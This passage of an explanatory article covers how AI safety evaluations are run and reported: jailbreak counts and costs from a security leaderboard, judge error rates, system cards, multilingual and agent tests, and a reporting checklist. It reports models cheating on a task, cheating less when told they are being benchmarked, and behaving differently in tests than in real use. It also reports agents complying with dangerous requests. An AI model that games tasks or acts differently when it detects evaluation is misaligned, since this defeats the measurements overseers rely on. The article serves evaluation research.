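| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The red-teamer's 500 combinations included 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 for Gemini, but none for the other two models. Without a jailbreak, all the models refused almost every request about chemicals and explosives, so an external benchmark of plain requests in those areas would not have shown most of the difference between the models.

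Some jailbreaks may have gone uncounted because of the judge's errors. In a sample that people checked, the judge missed 23.6% of successful answers and wrongly flagged 2.3% of unsuccessful ones. If those rates held for every combination, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to be measured at 75%. Timm and colleagues accept that they may have undercounted jailbreaks, but argue that this doesn't change the comparison between models. It does make the counts of zero less reliable, because a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests could have been missed.

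The cost figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses or internals, including GCG, because running them at this scale was too expensive. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore calls the results "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

None of the three evaluations can measure a held-out rate, because that requires the training data, and none can run a white-box attack on a closed model. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises the related problem that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

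### What developers report themselves

Developers have the weights and the training data, so they could publish all three results. But in 2024, Kaiyom and colleagues found that developers who reported safety results generally used a narrow and idiosyncratic set of benchmarks.

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, have sometimes made a different distinction, between results with and without safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a FAR.AI analysis from around the time of OpenAI's o1, argues that companies should report both. OpenAI did so for o1 on high-risk capabilities, such as help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic measured capabilities without safeguards by using versions of its models that seldom refuse.

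Testing a model without safeguards helps estimate how much harm a failure could do. External and adversarial tests estimate how often failures happen. A threat model needs both estimates, and if a system card gives only one, readers have to guess the other.

### Are three tests enough?

Critics can object that real use includes long conversations, other languages and agents that act on a user's behalf. One reply is that a test in any of these settings is still external if it uses a fixed set of prompts, or adversarial if it searches for failures.

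This works well for languages. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) covers 18 languages and uses both benchmarks and adversarial tests. It also works for conversations, since an evaluator can either follow a fixed script or adapt each message to the model's last answer. But the evaluator has to report the results separately. Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026), which compares single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 models, recommends a manual review whenever the two rates differ by more than 15 points. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has an interest in concluding that standard benchmarks miss risks.

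Testing agents requires a different definition of failure. Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' votes, tested 15 open-weight models as agents in December 2026. It ran each of 735 dangerous requests from real conversations five times on each model in an isolated environment.

According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), the models complied in about 15% of runs on average. The most compliant, MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of single runs, and on 68.3% of requests it complied at least once in five runs. In 29.5% of cases, a model took an action before finally refusing, which a judge that read only the final message would have missed.

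Models that recognise a test are a harder problem, because all three tests rely on a model behaving the same way in testing as in use. Adding more prompts doesn't help if the model recognises those too.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, the rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative, and it concerns cheating rather than harmful requests.

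Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with their decisions in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

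So the reply holds for new languages, conversations and agents, but not for models that recognise tests. For those models, an evaluator needs to compare test results with real use, or at least run the same prompts with and without signs that they belong to a test. If the results differ, none of the three rates is a reliable estimate of how the model will behave with users.

### What to report

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) offers a checklist for people who design safety benchmarks. To compare held-out, external and adversarial results for one model, readers need these details:

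- the exact model version, the system prompt and chat template, the sampling settings, and any filters, which should be the same in every test
- the metric for each test, and whether the model wrote its own answers or only ranked existing ones
- the source of each prompt set, how many prompts remain after removing near-duplicates, and the mix of harm types
- what the evaluator checked for contamination, and which training data nobody outside the developer could check
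- the judge and its rubric, with error rates from a human-checked sample of each set of answers
- the attack method, the access it needed, and whether the evaluator optimised it on this model or transferred it from another
- the attack's budget, restarts and tries per request, and whether one harmful answer in several counts as a success
- the harmful response rate on the attacked requests without the attack
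- the number of harmful answers and prompts behind every rate, with confidence intervals and, for claims about a training method, results from several training runs
- over-refusal and capability under the same settings
- the limit for each test, when the evaluator set it, and the threat model behind any combined score.
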